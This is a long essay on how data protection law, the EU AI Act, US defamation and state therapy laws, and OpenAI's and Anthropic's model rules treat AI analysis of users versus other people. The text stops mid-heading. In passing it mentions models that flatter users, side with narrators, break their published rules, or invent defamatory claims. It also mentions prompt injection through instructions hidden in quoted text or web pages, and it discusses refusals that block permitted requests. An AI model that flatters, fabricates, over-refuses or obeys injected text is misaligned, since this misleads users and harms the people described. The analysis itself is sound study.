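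The GDPR does not cover what someone does in "a purely personal or household activity". *I tweet therefore I am subject to data protection law* (Van Alsenoy, 2016) reports that while the EU was negotiating the law, the member states seemed inclined to widen this exemption and the European Parliament wanted to keep it narrow. They settled on the wording of the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, so the Court of Justice's rulings on the old exemption still matter. *Recital 18 Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities* (gdpr-info.eu), which explains the exemption, lists correspondence and social networking as possible private uses, but says companies that provide the means for them still have to comply.

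The first important ruling, in 2003, concerned Bodil Lindqvist, a catechist in a Swedish parish. She had made web pages about herself and 18 colleagues without telling them, and mentioned that one of them had injured her foot and was working half-time. The Court held that the exemption doesn't cover publishing information on the internet to an indefinite number of people, and that the foot injury was health data.

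František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, lost the exemption without publishing anything. After attacks on his family and house, he put up a camera that also filmed the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. In 2014 the Court ruled that filming a public space was not "purely" personal, but that his interest in protecting his family could still make the filming lawful. A similar interest may make it lawful for the woman in request 5 to give a lawyer evidence of what her partner has done.

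Request 2 is well within the household exemption, because the girlfriend has a private reason to ask about a private message and shows the answer to nobody. Ireland's Data Protection Commission says in *What is the household exemption?* that the exemption lasts until someone uses the data professionally or commercially or makes it public.

Request 4 is harder. A report sent to a few relatives has a limited audience, unlike Lindqvist's web pages, and sending it is a form of correspondence. But in 2018 the Court refused the exemption to Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland who took notes on the people they visited and didn't tell them, because preaching reached beyond the preachers' own private lives. A campaign to turn an ex's family against her arguably reaches beyond the user's private life too. I think a court could decide either way about the relatives, but it would be much less likely to exempt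 a user who also wrote to the ex's clients. Without the exemption, he would need a legal basis for what he did and would owe her much the same duties as a company would.

### What a company needs before it can process someone else's data

Companies need one of six legal bases to process personal data. For the user's own data, an AI company can rely on its contract with her or on her consent. Neither works for her boyfriend's data, because he isn't a party to the contract and hasn't consented. That leaves "legitimate interests", which requires the company to have a lawful purpose, need the data for it, and show that his rights don't outweigh it. This is easy enough to argue for a single puzzling text, since the user wants an answer, the assistant can't interpret the text without reading it, and the boyfriend loses little. The argument is much weaker if the company keeps his text for years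 or trains a model on it, because answering her requires neither.

Information about health, sex life, sexual orientation, religion and a few other subjects has extra protection, and legitimate interests are not enough to justify processing it. This can include inferred information. Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required officials to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, for publication online. Readers can usually deduce someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name, and the Court held that publishing data that allows this deduction was processing of specially protected data. A year later, in a case about Meta, it added that the protection doesn't depend on whether the information is correct. An assistant's mistaken guess that a user's ex has a personality disorder could therefore be health data about her.

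Here the law does distinguish between the user and other people, about as sharply as the argument from consent would. A user can explicitly consent to an assistant processing what she writes about her own depression, but she can't consent on her sister's behalf. The other exceptions, such as those for information that the person has obviously made public or that someone needs for a legal claim, rarely help. On a strict reading, a company has no clear right to let Europeans ask its assistant whether a relative might be depressed.

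The Court seems unlikely to go that far. In 2019 it had to apply the same prohibition to Google, whose search results contain a lot of information about other people's illnesses and convictions. It applied the prohibition only within the company's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities" and only after someone had asked for a link to be removed. If the Court treated assistants similarly, they could answer such questions, but their providers would have to act when the person concerned complained.

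### Rights that depend on knowing

The ex has legal rights over her data, but she may never learn that a company holds it. A company that gets her data from someone else normally has to tell her within a month. She can ask for a copy, have mistakes corrected, object to the processing and in some cases demand deletion. However, the company needn't contact her if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A company that knows her only as "my ex" usually couldn't find her, so it can publish a general privacy notice instead, which she has no reason to read if she doesn't use the product.

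Even if she finds out, she has to show the company which chats are about her. Those chats also contain the user's secrets, and her right to a copy must not harm other people's rights, so the company would have to remove much of what the user wrote about himself.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, and it produced a false story that he had murdered two of his sons. He complained to Norway's data protection authority in 2025. The ex, however, could type in her own name repeatedly and still not see what the model had written about her for someone else.

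Limiting how long companies keep such material and what else they do with it would be a better remedy than stricter notification, since it protects third parties who never learn they were discussed. If companies had to notify everyone users discussed, they would tell the controlling partner in request 5 that the woman he lives with had asked about abuse.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

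In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* describes two relevant amendments. One would clarify that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, and the other would newly permit the processing of sensitive data for the same purposes.

In May 2026 a compromise text among the member states deleted the first of these, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). It was back by 21 October, when the member states agreed their position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they kept the existing definition of personal data and added safeguards under which companies could train models on sensitive data.

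People disagree about how much the change would matter. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EU's data protection authorities consider it unnecessary because they have already confirmed that legitimate interests can justify training a model. But *AI* (2026), from Max Schrems's campaign group noyb, argues that the new wording would assume that the company's interest prevails whenever it processes data "in the context of AI", including data about people who have never been its customers. If so, the company would no longer have to weigh the boyfriend's interests before using his text.

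The proposed text preserves the right to object, but none of it is law yet. Parliament must settle its position before the institutions can negotiate, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected it to do so in February. As of December 2026, the GDPR's rules on these matters are unchanged.

### The manager's request under the AI Act

The EU has already amended its AI Act, a separate law on AI systems, with changes that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists two new bans that began on 2 December. One covers AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent. This ban depends on whether the person shown consented, regardless of who requested the image, but no similar ban exists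 for psychological descriptions.

Two older bans matter more for request 6, in which a manager wants a profile of an employee from her work messages. One forbids AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limit this ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning data that a system extracts from someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, though the ban's own wording mentions neither faces nor voices and could be read to cover the manager's request. HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that keystrokes can count as biometric data. On that reading, whether the ban covers the request depends on the kind of data the manager uploads.

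| Material about the employee | What the assistant infers her feelings from | Covered by the emotion ban? |
|---|---|---|
| Emails and chat messages | The meaning of her words | No |
| A log of how she types | Keystrokes | Yes |
| A recorded call | Her tone of voice | Yes |
| A written transcript of that call | The meaning of her words | No |
| A video of a meeting | Her face and gestures | Yes |

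The same rule would apply to a teacher who wanted to know how a pupil felt. The ban would cover inferring the pupil's feelings from a classroom video, but not from an essay.

Oddly, an assistant may tell the manager that his employee is resentful if it infers this from her emails, but not if it infers it from her voice. The ban exists because such inferences are unreliable and because employees and students are in a weak position, and both reasons apply to emails too. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, agrees with the Commission's reading but points out that the guidelines aren't binding, so the Court of Justice could still interpret the ban more broadly.

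The ban on social scoring has no biometric requirement, so it can cover text. It applies when an AI system evaluates people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted characteristics, and the resulting score leads to bad treatment. That treatment must be unjustified, disproportionate, or in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. In the Commission's view, a score can be a number, a ranking or a label.

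Suppose the manager uploads a year of the employee's messages, the assistant labels her "low in resilience", and she loses a promotion for that reason. That could meet every condition, particularly if the manager also uploaded her posts about her divorce. But the Commission exempts lawful evaluations for a specific, legitimate purpose, and a manager who uses an employee's work messages to assess her work will say that his evaluation qualifies. A one-off question about a single email would probably not count as scoring.

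The 26% integrity score that Doe's ex circulated is closer to a social score than anything the manager is likely to ask for. But the Act imposes no obligations on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so it wouldn't bind the user in request 4. The ban also covers putting scoring systems on the market, but it would be hard to argue that a general assistant is a scoring system because one user asked it for a score.

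A third ban covers predicting crimes from someone's profile or personality alone. It mainly targets the police and organisations acting for them, so it doesn't prevent the woman in request 5 from asking whether her partner is dangerous. But the principle behind it, according to the Commission's guidelines, is that people should be judged on what they have actually done, and that suits her question well.

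Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since August 2025, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written about a year after the bans took effect, found no announced enforcement. The Act's high-risk rules, which start on 2 December 2027, may matter more to the manager. They cover AI systems intended for evaluating workers, including from text, and will require employers to inform staff about them. The employee has an advantage over the ex because the GDPR already applies to her employer, and she knows whom to ask for a copy of whatever it holds on her.

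### Defamation by a circulated report

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. If a user there sends his ex's relatives a damning analysis of her, her most obvious claim is for defamation. She would have to show that he communicated a false statement of fact about her to someone else, that it was damaging to her reputation, and that he was at least careless about whether it was true. She would have no defamation claim against him if he kept the analysis to himself. Defamation law applies only to analysis of other people, because nobody can defame themselves.

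In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court held that calling a statement an opinion doesn't protect it from a defamation suit if it implies facts that can be proved false. "She's such a narcissist" is probably just an insult, but "She meets seven of the nine criteria for narcissistic personality disorder" sounds like the result of an assessment. Presenting a judgment in this clinical form, or as a score, makes it more persuasive but also easier to sue over.

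Telling only a few people is not a defence to defamation. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency had wrongly told five subscribers, in confidence, that a Vermont building contractor had filed for bankruptcy. The Supreme Court let the contractor keep $50,000 in compensatory damages and $300,000 in punitive damages. Because the report concerned a purely private matter, the contractor didn't have to prove that the agency knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A report on somebody's ex also normally concerns a private matter.

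A user also cannot avoid liability by saying that ChatGPT wrote the statement, since someone who repeats a libel is generally as liable as its author. A notice that the content may be unverified would weaken his position, because it shows that he was warned. The woman in request 5 faces less legal risk if she tells her sister that her partner controls her money. Truth is a defence, and many states also protect good-faith warnings to someone with a reason to hear them.

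Whether the company is liable is much less clear. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked the claim and never published it. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT came with warnings about errors and partly because the one person who read the claim hadn't believed it. The relatives in request 4 might well believe the report, and they would see it without the warnings if the user removed them. Companies may also invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people write, but it is unsettled whether that includes text their own models compose. In request 4, the user would have supplied the accusations and the model the score.

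### State laws on AI therapy

In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The law defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve an individual's mental health. It exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. Companies that make general assistants will presumably claim this exemption.

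This law restricts analysis of the user more than analysis of other people. A chatbot that diagnoses a user's depression and suggests a treatment is doing what the law reserves for professionals. If it tells her that her ex is a narcissist, it isn't treating the ex. The law is meant to protect clients, which he is not, but it could still cover an answer about him if a company marketed the chatbot as a therapist and the answer was part of the user's own therapy.

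Illinois also forbids licensed therapists from letting AI detect emotions or mental states. A therapist who pasted a man's texts into ChatGPT to find out whether he was depressed would probably break that rule, but the rule wouldn't stop his wife from doing the same.

Nevada passed a similar law two months earlier, which bars companies from presenting their AI systems as able to provide professional mental health care. In Utah, companies that run mental health chatbots must disclose that the user is talking to AI and generally may not sell or share what users type. The legislature meant to protect users, but the limit on selling and sharing also protects a husband whose wife has typed in his secrets. Since January 2026, California has banned AI products from using terms that imply that a licensed health professional is giving the advice.

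California's general privacy law comes closer to recognising third parties, because it treats inferences a business uses to profile someone as that person's information. But the right to deletion covers only what the business collected from the person who asks, so a woman in Los Angeles can make the company delete what she has told its assistant about herself, but her ex can't use that right to delete what she has told it about him.

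## What AI companies' rules say about users and other people

The law leaves most decisions about private uses of an AI assistant, such as a woman at home asking about her boyfriend, to the company that runs the assistant. The largest AI companies publish some of these decisions as rules for how their models should behave and how customers may use them.

### Rules for the model and rules for the customer

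OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, and OpenAI trains them to follow it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) does much the same for Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic uses the text in training. A usage policy, by contrast, lists what customers may not do with the model, and they must accept it to use the product.

A manager who gets ChatGPT to profile an employee may have broken OpenAI's usage policy and could lose his account, even if ChatGPT wrote the profile without objecting. If ChatGPT flatters him in a way the Model Spec discourages, the failure is OpenAI's, not his. A refusal doesn't prove that the user broke a rule either. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* warns that its safeguards may block answers to people who have followed the rules.

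A published rule is weak evidence of how a model will answer. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the same about the version of 29 October 2026. That version reorganises the document around five values, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it similar to its predecessor in philosophy and in practice, so the 2025 rules on privacy probably still hold in substance. Claude's constitution dates from January 2026.

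### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's models follow a chain of command in which OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who built the app, then the user's. According to OpenAI, text that a user quotes has no authority. If a user pasted in a message from a boyfriend that ended with "please don't put this into ChatGPT", the model wouldn't have to obey, although it could take the sentence as evidence of what he wants. This is a sensible rule, because a model that obeyed quoted text could be hijacked by instructions hidden in a web page. But it also means that a third party can't forbid the analysis himself.

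The privacy rule in OpenAI's Model Spec gives people other than the user some protection. Under it, the model should not give out private or sensitive information about people, even if that information is somewhere online. Whether information counts as private depends partly on context, so the model may give an official's office number but not a personal one. In the same passage, OpenAI conceded that human norms about sensitive information are complicated and that its models might lack the context to apply them. For the time being, it let the models use sensitive information they found in documents as the chain of command directed.

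Another rule allows the model to translate, paraphrase or otherwise transform sensitive material that the user supplies. The model should generally assume that the user had the right to share the material, because OpenAI's terms forbid using its services to violate other people's rights.

Neither rule settles request 2, in which a user pastes in her partner's text and asks what he means. The privacy rule is mainly about disclosure, and she already has the text. The rule on transformation would let the model translate the text from Spanish or shorten it, but an interpretation adds something that isn't in the text. "He sounds tired" is almost a paraphrase, but "He may be depressed" is a new claim about his health, which neither she nor the model had before she asked. The assumption about rights doesn't settle the request either, because it concerns her permission to share the message, not his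 consent to having it interpreted. It also doesn't help with request 3, where the user supplies only memories of an ex.

The first version of the Model Spec, from May 2024, was more permissive. It told the model never to refuse "transforming or analyzing" what the user supplied, which would have included analyzing the boyfriend's text.

The Model Spec comes closest to distinguishing between users and other people in its rules on politics. OpenAI doesn't want its models to produce material that manipulates the political views of particular people. In one example, a user asks for persuasion aimed at themselves. OpenAI warns that the user could be posing as the person to be manipulated, although the request looks harmless because people may ask to have their own minds changed. A manager could similarly submit an employee's self-assessment and write "this is mine". A rule that is more lenient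 about analysis of the user gives people a reason to claim that they are asking about themselves.

Later revisions affect how models should handle one-sided accounts. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company extended its self-harm guidance to delusions and mania in October 2025. Under that guidance, models should acknowledge users' feelings without reinforcing baseless beliefs. The guidance concerns the user's state of mind, but it might have protected Jane Doe better than any rule about third parties, because the reports on her allegedly grew out of her ex's delusions. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and the question "Why is my ex such a narcissist?" contains one.

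In December 2025, OpenAI also added principles for users aged 13 to 17. When a teenager seems to be at real risk, the model should encourage them to involve parents or other trusted adults. This rule applies if a sixteen-year-old who has stopped eating asks ChatGPT about herself, but not if her mother asks about her, so in this case OpenAI is more cautious when the user asks about herself.

Of the five values in the current version, care has the most to do with third parties. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. The boyfriend is affected, so a model that acts with care has to consider him. Another value, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and his girlfriend can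 hardly understand her relationship without understanding him. A pasted message is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

The new version is clearer about what happens after the analysis. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as the user's decision. A model could take the same approach with the teenager who wants "receipts" to show her parents, by asking what she hopes will happen when they read them.

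### OpenAI's usage policy, read literally

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are stricter as written than the Model Spec. They apply to everyone who uses OpenAI's services, with no exception for private use, and prohibit "evaluation or classification of individuals" based on their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data. OpenAI's examples include profiling and inferring sensitive attributes.

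A user who asks ChatGPT "Is my ex a narcissist?" is asking it to classify an individual by her behaviour and traits, so the ban, read literally, covers request 3. It also covers request 1, because the user who uploads her journal is an individual too, and the clause makes no exception for people who consent. OpenAI did make that exception in the neighbouring bans on facial recognition databases and on the use of someone's likeness. Read this way, the clause would also stop a user from taking a personality quiz in ChatGPT or getting help with a reference for a hard-working colleague.

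OpenAI almost certainly doesn't intend the clause to cover private questions about a partner or an ex. The section on real-world ties that it added to the Model Spec in October 2025 has examples about relationship advice, which is difficult to give without taking some view of the partner. The clause looks like a shortened version of the EU's ban on social scoring, without the conditions about unfair treatment. The policy's changelog supports that guess, since it records an update on 29 January 2025 to clarify "prohibitions under applicable laws", four days before the EU's bans took effect. If the clause has the same target as the EU's ban, it is aimed at institutions that rank people and doesn't cover a private question about an ex. However, the text doesn't include that limit, and users have only the text to guide them.

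The rule on emotions has the same fault, because it treats a manager and an employee alike even though the manager can dismiss the employee. OpenAI forbids inferring an individual's emotions in workplaces and schools unless there is a medical or safety reason. The rule isn't limited to biometric data, so a manager breaks it if he asks ChatGPT whether an employee's emails sound resentful, even though the equivalent EU ban probably doesn't cover this. The employee also breaks it if she asks whether her boss is angry with her.

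Other parts of the policy fit their cases better. OpenAI forbids people to profile others or distribute their private or sensitive information "without their authorization", and it also bans harassment and defamation. These rules closely fit request 4, the scored report for an ex's relatives. The authorisation condition also distinguishes users from other people, since a user can authorise a profile of herself. The policy requires human review before anyone automates high-stakes employment decisions, so the manager couldn't automate a promotion decision using a profile without that review. The rule about advice that needs a licence applies to people who build or offer tools for others, so it doesn't cover a man asking about his own ex.

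### What Anthropic tells Claude

Askell and colleagues distinguish Claude's principals (Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users) from people whose interests Claude should only give weight to, including third parties. If Claude negotiates for someone, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side, but it doesn't represent their interests.

In request 2, this means Claude works for the girlfriend and owes her boyfriend fairness. It can help her understand his message, as she asked, but it shouldn't please her by inventing a motive for him. He has no right to instruct it to stop. The distinction depends on whom Claude works for, so it applies whatever the topic, even if she only mentions her boyfriend in passing.

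Users also have specific protections that third parties lack. A business may restrict what Claude does for its customers, but it may not use Claude against them, for instance by having it collect their data illegally. A person whom a user describes depends instead on Claude's general judgement about harm.

Claude should respect a user's right to decide matters within their own life and purview. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally lean towards letting them choose. A user can therefore ask for a blunt account of her faults based on her journal, even if the answer will hurt. Whether to leave her boyfriend is also her decision, but whether his mother should read about his mental health isn't hers alone to decide. These cases differ in how the analysis is used, and the distinction is close to Mill's between private judgement and breach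 of an obligation.

When Claude weighs possible harm, it should consider whether the harm would fall only on people who have consented to it. It should also consider how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it would affect, whether Claude would cause it directly, and how much Claude's help adds to what anyone could find elsewhere.

In request 4, nearly all of these factors point towards refusing, because the ex hasn't agreed, the damage to her reputation could be lasting, and Claude would write the report itself. Consent is also missing in request 2, but the likely harm is small. In request 5, the partner who controls the money and the phone hasn't agreed either, but he mostly stands to lose that control. A lack of consent therefore makes Claude more cautious but doesn't give the third party a veto, which is roughly the position the American research regulators reached.

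The constitution also asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and to choose the reply that would serve them best overall. Most people who ask whether an ex is a narcissist are hurt and trying to understand what happened, but a few want material to use against the ex. Claude can discuss what the ex did without diagnosing a disorder, whichever kind of person is asking. That reply helps the first group almost as much as a diagnosis would and gives the second no diagnosis to circulate.

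Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a set of rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution emphasizes character and virtue. This emphasis lets Claude treat a man who asks about his wife's possible dementia differently from a man who wants a dossier on someone, even though no rule was written for either case. But a third party can't look up how Claude will treat a question about her.

### Anthropic's usage policy

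Anthropic applies its usage policy to anyone who submits something to its products, explicitly including individuals using Claude.ai. Some parts apply to every user and purpose, while others apply only to uses that Anthropic considers high-risk.

Most of the relevant rules are under a heading about surveillance, censorship and law enforcement. One forbids giving people scores or ratings for their trustworthiness or social behaviour "without notification or their consent". If Doe's ex had used Claude to produce the 26% integrity score he circulated, whether he broke this rule would depend on how the word "or" is read. If notification is enough, he could say that he complied, since he emailed the reports to Doe. Anthropic presumably wants people to know before they are scored, but the wording doesn't require it.

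The next rule forbids building or supporting "emotional recognition systems or techniques" that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Unlike OpenAI's rule, it isn't limited to work and school. Request 2 asks whether a curt text means that a boyfriend is hurt, which calls for inferring an emotion, so a very literal reader could apply the ban to it. But a woman trying to understand one message isn't conducting surveillance, and the verbs "build" and "support" suggest that Anthropic had developers in mind.

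The section ends with an exception that matters more than either rule. It doesn't prohibit analysis "that individuals have agreed to", and one of Anthropic's examples is a consumer app where a user has opted in. The user who uploads her journal may therefore ask for a score. Her ex hasn't agreed, so scoring him is still banned unless somebody notifies him. This is the clearest example in either company's documents of a rule that treats analysis of the user and of other people differently because of consent. The exception would also cover the couple who asked ChatGPT to interpret them to each other, if they had used Claude, because both had agreed.

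Anthropic's rules on profiles depend mostly on purpose. People may not compile dossiers on someone to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. They also may not combine personal data from several sources into profiles for sale or disclosure without the person's "awareness and agreement" if the purpose is to further a use the policy already prohibits. A report meant to humiliate an ex in front of her family has such a purpose, because the policy bans humiliating people. A woman who compiles a history of her brother's illness for his doctor has no prohibited purpose, even if he never agreed.

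Anthropic counts "assessing, diagnosing, or treating a mental health condition" as a high-risk recommendation and requires a qualified person to review any such recommendation before it reaches someone who might rely on it. This makes sense for a company that runs a therapy app, but it is very hard to apply when a user asks Claude whether she might be depressed. Read literally, the rule would require a clinician to review the reply before she saw it.

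Anthropic exempts general information about how a condition works, as long as Claude doesn't apply it to the individual's circumstances. It also exempts help with understanding a diagnosis a professional has already made. So Claude may explain narcissistic personality disorder to the man asking about his ex, and help another man understand his brother's diagnosed depression. Neither exemption covers checking the ex against the criteria one by one. The suggestion that a husband have his wife checked for dementia is harder to classify, because it involves interpreting her symptoms but sends her to someone qualified to do so.

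People who receive high-risk advice, or who are the subject of a decision based on it, must be told clearly that AI produced the advice. This helps the employee in request 6, because Anthropic lists evaluating a worker's performance or behaviour among the high-risk uses. Her manager may use Claude to evaluate her if a qualified person reviews the result and she knows that AI was used. He may well be qualified to judge her work, but he may not be qualified to review a psychological profile of her. The requirement doesn't cover the ex, who has received no advice and faces no decision, so nobody has to tell her that Claude described her.

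### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large companies tend to write shorter rules that refer to the law. Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bars people from tracking or monitoring others without their consent, and from using personal data without consent where the law requires it. Whether the girlfriend may paste in a text therefore depends on data protection law, which mostly exempts her.

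Meta came closest to a rule about inference. Its 2025 acceptable use policy for Llama 4 forbids people from inferring private or sensitive information about individuals, including health information, unless they have obtained the right to do so under applicable law. Answering "Is my ex depressed?" requires that kind of inference. But the law rarely grants or denies a private person the right to make such guesses, so it is often unclear whether the policy allows them. People can also run Llama on their own computers, where Meta would seldom learn of a breach.

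In its code of conduct for businesses that use its AI services, Microsoft has banned the persistent tracking of a person without their valid consent, which could matter to the manager if he fed in an employee's messages month after month. xAI gave the least detail. In its January 2025 policy, it told users to be good humans, obey the law and not harm people, and it prohibited violating someone's privacy. These companies often revise their policies, so the wording may have changed.

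### The seven requests under the two companies' rules

The entries below are interpretations, because OpenAI and Anthropic didn't write their rules with these requests in mind. "Literally restricts" means a rule's wording covers the request, although the company probably didn't intend it to.

| Request | OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI's usage policy | Claude's constitution | Anthropic's usage policy |
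|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Patterns in the user's own journal | Allows | Literally restricts | Allows, as the user's own choice | Allows, short of a diagnosis |
| 2. "What does he mean?" | Leaves open | Leaves open | Probably allows | Probably allows |
| 3. "Is my ex a narcissist?" | Leaves open, but the model should question the premise | Literally restricts | Leaves open, after weighing harm | Allows general information, restricts a diagnosis |
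| 4. Scored report for an ex's relatives | Probably restricts | Restricts | Restricts | Restricts |
| 5. "Is this abuse?" | Allows | Probably allows, since the question is about conduct | Allows | Allows |
| 6. Profile of an employee | Leaves open | Restricts | Leaves open, with much weight on the employee's interests | Allows with qualified review and disclosure |
| 7. A child's behaviour | Allows | Literally restricts | Probably allows | Allows, short of a diagnosis |

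The companies agree about request 4, for reasons that concern harassment and circulation more than psychology. They disagree about request 6. OpenAI's policy forbids the profile, while Anthropic's allows an evaluation of the worker if a competent person checks it and the worker is told.

OpenAI's two documents also conflict on request 3. A model that follows the Model Spec might discuss the ex's behaviour, question the label and leave the rest to the user. That would help the user do something the usage policy, as written, prohibits. If OpenAI wants to permit such conversations, it could adopt the conditions the EU attached to its own ban and limit the policy's clause to scores or labels that lead to unjustified treatment.

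### Whether the models follow the rules

Because the Model Spec is public, outsiders can test models against it. OpenAI was the first to test its own models this way, and in February 2025 it reported early results on how well they followed the document. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI announced that it was releasing the test prompts for others to use.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audited 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' published guidelines. An automated system turned each statement into test prompts, and other models judged whether the answers complied. The audit found gaps in compliance of up to 20% between developers. Using models as judges is a weakness, but the researchers had a good reason to include each developer's own models, because a developer's model should at least satisfy a judge from the same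 developer when both are supposed to work from the same rules.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to requests about other people. It tested 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on scenarios in which two legitimate values conflict. In the scenarios where the models disagreed most, five OpenAI models broke the Model Spec between 5 and 13 times as often as in the rest. The researchers traced much of this to rules that contradicted each other or were too vague to settle the case. When a user pastes in a text for analysis, helpfulness to the user conflicts with someone else's privacy, and the Model Spec doesn't rank the two for such requests. Models will therefore probably answer them inconsistently, even if each tries to follow its rules.

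Those tests covered the guidelines in general. Yuan and colleagues came closest to comparing how models treat users and other people, but they changed the narrator and kept the subject much the same. The models they tested sided more readily with a first-person narrator, which none of these rules requires. To test whether models also treat the person analysed differently, one could give a model the same diary page, once as the user's own and once as an ex's, and compare how often it suggests a disorder. If it suggested depression for the ex but only asked the user about her sleep, the evidence could not explain the difference, because the page would be identical.

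A company can also change how a model behaves without changing its published rules about third parties. On 29 October 2026, the day of the new Model Spec, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to use less flattering language, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The update applied to Free and Go users and people who hadn't signed in, but the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers didn't change. Two men who ask ChatGPT the same question about the same woman may therefore get answers that favour them to different degrees, depending on their plans.

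## Which rule an assistant should follow, tested on seven requests

OpenAI and Anthropic leave several of the seven requests open, and some of their clauses restrict requests that the companies probably never had in mind. A single plain rule might do better. Five candidates cover the positions people usually take:

- (a) Equal treatment: the assistant holds every psychological analysis to the same standards of accuracy and care, whoever it is about.
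- (b) Refusal: the assistant analyses the user on request, but doesn't interpret the mind or behaviour of any third party.
- (c) No diagnosis: the assistant may discuss what third parties did and what might explain it, but never says that they have, or probably have, a named disorder.
- (d) Output and use: the assistant helps the user understand anyone in private, but doesn't write scores, dossiers or reports for circulation.
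- (e) Qualified answers: the assistant answers, but says how uncertain it is, offers other explanations and returns to what the user can choose to do.

The table gives the result of each rule for each request. Entries in italics are results that the rule's own defenders would probably reject.

| Request | (a) Equal treatment | (b) Refusal | (c) No diagnosis | (d) Output and use | (e) Qualified answers |
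|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Patterns in the user's own journal | Answers | *Answers, but can't discuss anyone else in it* | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| 2. "What does he mean?" | Answers | Refuses | Answers | Answers | Gives several readings |
| 3. "Is my ex a narcissist?" | Declines to diagnose, for lack of evidence | Refuses | Discusses what she did | *May diagnose her in private* | Gives several explanations |
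| 4. Scored report for an ex's relatives | *Writes it if the evidence is good* | Refuses | *Writes it without naming a disorder* | Refuses | *Writes it with caveats* |
| 5. "Is this abuse?" | Answers | *Refuses* | Answers | Answers | *Answers, but may make excuses for him* |
| 6. Profile of an employee | *Writes it if the evidence is good* | Refuses | *Writes it without naming a disorder* | Refuses | *Writes it with caveats* |
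| 7. A child's behaviour | Answers | *Refuses* | *Answers, but on a broad reading can't mention a possible disorder* | Answers | Gives several explanations |

### Treating everyone alike, or refusing

Equal treatment does better on request 3 than one might expect, because the same standard can lead to different answers about different people. An assistant that demands good evidence for every diagnosis won't diagnose the man's ex, since his account alone is poor evidence about her.

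Equal treatment is harder to defend when the evidence is good. Suppose the user in request 4 has four years of his ex's messages, enough for the assistant to write an accurate report on her. If she asked for that report herself, to show her sister, the assistant would write it. Under equal treatment, it must also write the report for him to send to her relatives, which few defenders of the rule would accept. They can reply that care, unlike accuracy, includes care for the person in the report, and that she agreed in one case and not in the other. That is a good reply, but it brings back the difference between users and other people that the rule was meant to remove. Request 6 has the same problem, because an employee may want a frank profile of herself that she would never want her manager to read.

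Developers can at least test whether a model judges users and other people alike. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes a method that rewrites a first-person story from the Am I the Asshole forum as one about "Person A". A model then compares the verdicts on the two versions to check whether the narrator was excused for something Person A was blamed for.

Refusal fails worst on request 5, where the woman whose partner controls her money and phone gets no answer. With an exception for danger, the assistant would have to analyse the partner before it knew whether the analysis was allowed, because it can't tell whether he is dangerous without considering what he does and what he is likely to do next.

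The rule is also hard to keep when the user asks only about herself. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), an AI system drew conclusions about people from the data on their phones. Of these conclusions, 70.3% were about the phone's user, but another 23.9% were about the "user or someone close to them". One was that the user, or a person close to them, had had a traumatic or stressful experience involving memory loss. A system can't follow a rule that lets it describe only one of these two people if it can't tell which one it is describing.

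### Restricting what the assistant says or writes

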